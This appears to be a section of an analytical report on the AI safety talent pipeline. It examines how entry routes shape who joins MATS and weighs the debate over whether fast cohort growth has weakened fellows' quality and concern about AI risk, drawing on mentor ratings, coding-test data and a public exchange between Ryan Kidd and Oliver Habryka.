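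These changes make degrees harder to compare over time. A policy adviser with a master's degree and ten years in government lowers the share of fellows with doctorates, but may have far more relevant experience than a new PhD. Comparing degrees over time among empirical-track applicants only would show more clearly whether the pool of machine-learning researchers had changed.

### Whether a change of route changes who enters

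If different groups discover AI safety in different ways, a shift between routes should change who arrives. The 2024 EA Survey gives some reason to expect this, although it covered effective altruism rather than AI safety. 80,000 Hours was where 19.5% of women and 14.3% of men had first heard of the movement, while 11.4% of women and 7.2% of men had first heard of it through a local or university group. Podcasts were the first source for 4.4% of women and 8.3% of men. As noted earlier, women were also more likely than men to have heard of it from someone they knew, and much less likely to have found it through LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten.

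Suppose there are three men for every woman overall, as there were among MATS applicants for winter 2024–25. Given these differences, women would make up about 36% of the people who came through personal contacts and 31% of those from 80,000 Hours, but only 15% of those from podcasts, 13% from LessWrong and 10% from Astral Codex Ten. A shift from LessWrong to career advice would therefore raise the share of women, while a shift to podcasts would hardly change it.

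Even so, a change in the routes applicants took is unlikely to explain most of the rise in women's share at MATS. On these figures, about two-fifths of all applicants would have had to come through 80,000 Hours instead of LessWrong to raise that share by seven percentage points. That is far too large a shift for four consecutive cohorts, especially since LessWrong's share had already fallen sharply by 2019. New tracks, wider advertising or a general increase in women's interest in AI could all have contributed.

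How survey respondents found effective altruism also differed by ethnicity. About 22% of non-White respondents first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, compared with 13% of White respondents. Podcasts were less common as a first source among non-White respondents (3%) than among White respondents (9%). Non-White respondents were also twice as likely to say that the movement's online courses had been important for getting involved (12% compared with 6%). This suggests that courses like BlueDot's may reach people whom podcasts and local social circles miss.

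But when people joined could explain some of these differences. Newer members are more likely to have come through 80,000 Hours, so if they are also more diverse for some other reason, 80,000 Hours will appear to attract a more diverse group even if it doesn't. Comparing men and women, or White and non-White people, who joined in the same year would reduce this problem.

The same route can also reach different audiences. The podcast listeners in the survey mostly reflect Sam Harris's audience, and a podcast by a different host could reach a very different group. The survey misses people who left, so if women who arrived through LessWrong were more likely than men to leave, it would understate how many women the forum had reached.

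## Whether growth has weakened the cohorts

MATS's ratings of its fellows show neither a fall nor a steady rise in technical quality since 2024. Critics worry mainly that newer fellows understand AI risk less well than earlier ones did, or care about it less, and the ratings provide much less evidence on those points. Most of the evidence concerns MATS because most of the public argument has been about it.

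### The case for dilution

Dilution is the claim that fast growth lowers the average ability, knowledge or concern about AI risk of the people who enter the field. The argument for it has four steps:

1. The people most concerned about AI risk applied first.
2. Later cohorts therefore contain more people who have had little exposure to the subject.
3. Programmes select for skills they can measure, such as coding, more than for understanding, so selection doesn't correct the problem.
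4. A field that grows too fast can't teach newcomers what its older members know.

Technical ability, understanding of AI risk and concern about it can change separately. A strong programmer may never have thought about why a system trained by trial and error might seek power, and someone who can explain this well may still take a job making models more capable.

The most concerned people may have applied first. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post by Ryan Kidd of MATS, guessed that the earliest cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. Once most of them had applied, their share of later and larger cohorts was bound to fall. But new people also build up years of interest. Someone who began reading about AI risk when ChatGPT came out had three years' exposure by the time MATS closed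 applications for summer 2026.

The number of fellows who understand AI risk well can also rise while their share falls. If all 31 fellows in summer 2022 understood it well and only half of the 98 in summer 2025 did, the number would still have risen from 31 to 49. The share matters more if fellows learn mainly from each other. Another commenter argued that people need high-quality peers to develop, and that the best researchers are drawn to a field with a lot of talent, even if the field is small.

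The same commenter compared the field's growth to "Eternal September". The phrase comes from Usenet, an early internet discussion network that took in so many new users in the 1990s that the existing ones could no longer teach them its customs. AI safety as a whole doesn't seem to be growing that fast. If it grows by 25% to 40% a year, and we ignore departures, between a fifth and two-sevenths of its members are in their first year. A university with three-year degrees copes with about a third of its students being in their first year. But universities employ people to teach, while in AI safety much of the teaching falls to researchers who are busy with other things.

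MATS has also reduced the number of fellows per mentor, which should make it easier for mentors to teach research skills. But this may do little to broaden fellows' knowledge of AI risk if mentors spend the extra time on the fellows' projects.

### The exchange between Kidd and Habryka

In his post, Kidd said he didn't really understand the fear of dilution. If outreach attracts many weak candidates, he argued, programmes like MATS and ARENA can keep their standards high, forums can change their moderation, and, as a last resort, funders can make fewer grants. He also argued that growth might not lower the field's average, because most clever people don't work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expected the larger field to achieve more.

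Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that selection gets harder as more people want to get in. Applicants work out what reviewers want and imitate it. Those who don't get what they think they deserve may turn hostile or push for lower standards, which he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd said he felt little of this pressure and that the bar at MATS had risen with every cohort for four years.

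That claim astonished Habryka, who thought it "very very obvious" that the quality of the median participant had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts. He said half the participants couldn't really explain at the end of the programme why AI might be an existential risk. He allowed that they might be better machine-learning researchers than their predecessors, but considered them worse contributors to the field. His complaint is mostly about understanding and concern, so a rise in technical ability wouldn't refute it.

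Kidd said that, in his experience, the claim about half the participants was wrong. As evidence that MATS was improving, he cited a falling acceptance rate, higher ratings from mentors, better job placements and higher scores on CodeSignal, a standardised coding test. He gave figures only for the acceptance rate.

The acceptance rate is the weakest of the four. Habryka pointed out that it would also fall if many people had come to want MATS on their CVs. Suppose 1,000 people apply because they want to work on AI safety, and then 1,000 more apply because the fellowship is famous. The acceptance rate halves, but MATS gains nothing and has a harder time telling the two groups apart. When another commenter made a similar objection, Kidd agreed that the figure wasn't meant to settle the matter alone.

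Applications are also a poor guide to how people will do. According to MATS, what people put in their applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. Rejecting more people therefore doesn't reliably produce better fellows, though it probably does screen out the weakest. Kidd said he would bet that the average participant in SPAR, which had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, had much less research impact than the average MATS fellow. Habryka didn't dispute this, since he wasn't claiming that selection at MATS was worse than useless.

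Better placements could reflect stronger fellows or more jobs for people with their skills. Habryka similarly guessed that mentors' ratings were rising because MATS had taken on more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill and had itself learned to find fellows who had it. Kidd said this was basically correct and that he saw it as "a feature, not a bug".

Despite the tone of their exchange, Kidd and Habryka agree that MATS increasingly selects for research ability, and that many mentors don't put much weight on knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd thinks the change Habryka had noticed was a shift from theoretical to empirical research. He adds that most of the technical mentors Habryka rates highly seem to believe people can learn strategy on the job. Habryka agrees that they often can, but feels "very doomy" about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about existential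 risk.

MATS has tried to teach strategy through workshops and reading groups, but Kidd reported that few fellows engaged with them. One commenter suggested this was because fellows compete for funding to extend their projects. Kidd replied that MATS had given extensions to 75% of the previous cohort, so the pressure might not be so strong. A fellow with a good chance of an extension may still prefer to spend the evening on an experiment rather than at a reading group.

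Simon Lermen, who was a fellow in both summer 2023 and summer 2025, partly agreed with each side. He guessed that quality had gone down slightly. The 2023 cohort had more people who impressed him a lot, but also more who were very incompetent. Some fellows he met in 2025 seemed not to be particularly concerned about existential risk or never to have thought about it, but he believed that most were very concerned. In a poll he ran that summer, a significant minority appeared to have preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

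Lermen's account is the most useful of the three because he saw both cohorts from the inside, but he is one person remembering events two years apart. Habryka's impression depends on which fellows he happened to talk to, and Kidd is defending the programme he runs. None of them counted how many fellows could explain the risk.

### What mentors' ratings show

MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (May 2026) compares mentors' ratings of fellows in four cohorts. Each rating, out of 10, is the average of scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment.

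| Cohort | Ratings | Mean | Median | Share at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
| January 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

Kidd wrote in November 2025 that mentors' ratings had consistently increased, but these figures don't support that. The January cohort hadn't started when he wrote, and the mean ratings for the three earlier cohorts went up slightly and then down. He may have been thinking of cohorts before summer 2024 or of a different rating.

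The ratings don't support the continuous decline Habryka describes either, at least in the qualities mentors were looking for. The January 2026 cohort has the highest mean of the four, and its share of high ratings is well above the previous summer's. Judging by the spread of the scores, chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large between two particular cohorts. But the largest of several gaps is more likely to look impressive by chance, and one good cohort doesn't show a trend. MATS concluded that there was no clear jump in quality.

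The ratings have other weaknesses as a measure of change. MATS kept changing its mentors, and different mentors may mean different things by a 7. Mentors may also expect more as the field matures, so fellows could improve while their ratings stayed the same. The scale is too coarse to distinguish a very good fellow from an exceptional one. A cohort could lose its two best people without visibly changing the mean, and that loss would matter if a handful of people produce most of the important research, as some commenters on Kidd's post believe.

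These cohorts are also a poor test of whether growth lowers quality. MATS suggests that holding the ratings steady while cohorts grew is a kind of improvement, but the number of ratings hardly changed, from 95 in summer 2024 to 93 in January 2026. The large expansion came earlier, between summer 2022 and summer 2024, and every figure in the table is consistent with the view that it weakened MATS.

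MATS also found that 62% of alumni whose last cohort was summer 2024 had published at least one paper, compared with 14% for January 2026. The difference is almost no evidence about quality, as MATS acknowledges, because the earlier group had about two years to publish and the later one about six months.

### What coding scores show

CodeSignal scores predicted who got into MATS but not how mentors rated them afterwards. MATS found that an applicant who was admitted had a higher score than one who wasn't 70% to 78% of the time. In data from several cohorts, the correlation between fellows' scores and their mentors' ratings was close to zero.

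The correlation among fellows may be near zero partly because people with low scores rarely got in. According to slides from a talk by Kidd, the median fellow in summer 2024 scored 520 out of 600. If nearly everyone in a cohort can program well, differences in their scores may matter little, even though a fellow who couldn't program at all would struggle. The correlation therefore doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant to research.

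Rising CodeSignal scores are poor evidence that fellows are getting better. If fellows who score 560 do no better than those who score 520, there is no reason to expect that raising the median from 520 to 560 will improve the cohort's research. The analysis recommended that MATS drop CodeSignal or give it less weight from autumn 2026. MATS still gave some winter 2027 applicants a coding test, though it may test different skills.

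The finding gives some support to the third step of the dilution argument, since MATS was choosing people partly on a measurable skill that didn't help predict which fellows would do better. But it doesn't show that the people MATS chose understood AI risk less well than those it rejected.

### Why the ratings say so little about concern

Mentors scored AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, but MATS published only the average of all four scores by cohort. That average would stay the same if both technical scores rose by one point and the other two fell by one point, which is roughly the change Habryka describes.

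Even the separate scores might not show it. MATS found that mentors tended to score a fellow high on everything or low on everything, which it calls a halo effect, so a single factor explained 60% to 70% of the variation. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments may assume that the fellow also cares about the right things, particularly if the two have spent three months talking mainly about experiments.

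Some people at MATS share the critics' worry. Chris Ackerman argued in a memo for filtering more aggressively on whether people are in AI safety for the right reasons, and MATS cites the memo in its analysis of applicants' engagement with AI safety. MATS also made mission alignment a topic in its planning for autumn 2026.

### How much concern matters

People who don't care about AI risk may make the problem worse. Another commenter on Kidd's post had helped with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's recruitment workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's clearest effect was on a participant who seemed uninterested in AI safety at first and then decided to work on it. A few months later, that participant left a job outside machine learning to work on capabilities (making models more powerful) at OpenAI.

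Kidd replies that this is rare at MATS, where he estimated that about 2% of alumni work on capabilities at frontier AI companies. Unless each of them does an enormous amount of harm, the programme would still do far more good than harm. The critics have a stronger reply about the 22% of alumni who, by his estimate, work on *safety* at for-profit companies. Habryka believes that safety researchers at the leading companies have come under pressure to understate the risks. If he's right, counting jobs with "safety" in the title will miss much of the damage. Kidd calls the concern valid but disagrees on balance.

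People also disagree about what kind of motivation to look for. One MATS mentor commented that they cared more about technical researchers wanting to understand deeply how intelligence works than about them worrying about existential risk. The mentor was disappointed by this standard too, because most projects at the latest poster session looked shallow. They blamed incentives as well as selection, saying that fellows' careers benefit most from a finished project that others can easily judge, even when the mentor would prefer them to spend three months thinking.

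Concern and understanding probably matter most for people who choose their own problems. An engineer on an established safety team can do useful work on a tool without having strong views about extinction, because someone else has decided the tool is needed. A founder or independent researcher has to make that decision alone. Kidd says about 10% of MATS alumni have founded something, so this isn't a negligible group.

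### The dispute over movement building

The fear of dilution is older than the recent cohorts. Kidd recalls an influential memo from 2022 that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would lower the quality of the field. By the following spring enough people were making similar criticisms that MATS responded. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, called three of them "real and important" and answered each:

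- **There aren't enough jobs.** Three alumni had already started teams or organisations that were hiring, and Kidd expected more employers and funders to appear.
- **Training people in AI speeds up dangerous progress.** The median fellow was already a master's or PhD student in a technical subject and would probably have worked in AI anyway. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship. Kidd thought one more typical fellow working on safety was worth five to ten more capabilities researchers.
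- **Newcomers will be naive or defer to their mentors.** Fellows had to write a research plan that named the threat they were addressing and explained how the project would help. MATS also mixed people from different research areas in housing and discussion groups, and let them change mentor.

The answer on jobs now looks too optimistic, because applications to MATS have grown faster than the field. The figure of five to ten capabilities researchers is a guess, but the argument about dangerous progress doesn't depend on that figure if only 2% of alumni go into capabilities work.

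The safeguards against unsuitable applicants have weakened. In 2023 MATS told its critics that fellows needed to know as much about AI safety as someone who had taken the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and that it advertised mainly through AI safety and effective altruism channels. As noted earlier, MATS has since put less weight on such knowledge, perhaps for good reasons. But because the requirement seems to have lapsed, MATS can no longer use its 2023 reply to answer the criticism that newcomers know too little.

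Three days after the reply, Kidd (2023) also argued in *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that more people should work on alignment at the same time, because there might not be enough time to rely on the existing teams. The field had no agreed method, so Kidd thought it should try several that were likely to fail for different reasons. Kidd added that new funders needed knowledgeable people to lead organisations and might otherwise choose worse leaders. The best objection is that adding newcomers doesn't add as many independent ideas if mentors choose their projects. One critic of the 2025 post thought this had happened at MATS, with new mentors setting "useless but easy problems". Kidd said MATS left the choice of mentors largely to a committee of experts and deliberately included some for diversity.

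Criticism from within the old community is another argument for letting in outsiders. Transformer cites a survey from about 2024 that asked 17 prominent AI safety experts what mistakes the community was making. Their main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Adding more people who had read the same essays wouldn't fix either problem. Kidd, who was told in his first month that he was joining a field for the exceptionally gifted, has written that he hopes AI safety will become "a much broader church".

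Transformer also makes the case for a popular movement. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told it that Congress will act on AI regardless, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks such a movement is "quite likely to do more harm than good", and names MATS among the organisations now sending young people into it. He told Transformer that a movement that tries to address everyone's worries could end up dropping existential risk, and could also squander the credibility of the field's experts.

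His objection is hard to dismiss for a movement, which has to accept more or less anyone who turns up and will tend to campaign on whatever brings in the most people. It applies much less to a fellowship that turns most applicants away. MATS can recruit widely and still require every fellow to understand the risks, though reviewers then spend more time on applications and miss some good candidates among the others.

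### How to measure understanding and concern

MATS has come closest to measuring understanding, by asking summer 2026 applicants to rank AI risks. The average score was about 69 out of 100. The top fifth of applicants averaged 95 and the bottom fifth 41. These scores come from one round, so they show no trend. The question also measures agreement with MATS's ranking, which an applicant could learn in an afternoon, more than the ability to defend it.

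In a comment on Kidd's post, Lermen proposed a better test. Without internet access, applicants would answer basic questions, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, might come to seek power. If MATS gave each cohort the same questions and hid the year from the graders, it could see whether understanding had fallen. Testing fellows again at the end of the program would show how much they had learned and directly check Habryka's claim about half of them. Applicants would soon prepare for the questions, so MATS would do better to test fellows after admission, when their answers can't affect whether they get in.

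Concern is harder to measure because applicants have an obvious reason to profess it. Ordering Yudkowsky's book at least costs money, so it is some evidence of concern, but plenty of worried people disagree with him, and others may buy the book out of curiosity. MATS could anonymously survey fellows on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they would turn down a better-paid job in capabilities, then compare the answers with the jobs the fellows hold two years later.

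MATS already has mentors' separate scores for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment in earlier cohorts. The halo effect makes these scores unreliable, but if they have fallen since summer 2024 while the technical scores rose, that would be the first numerical support for Habryka's view.
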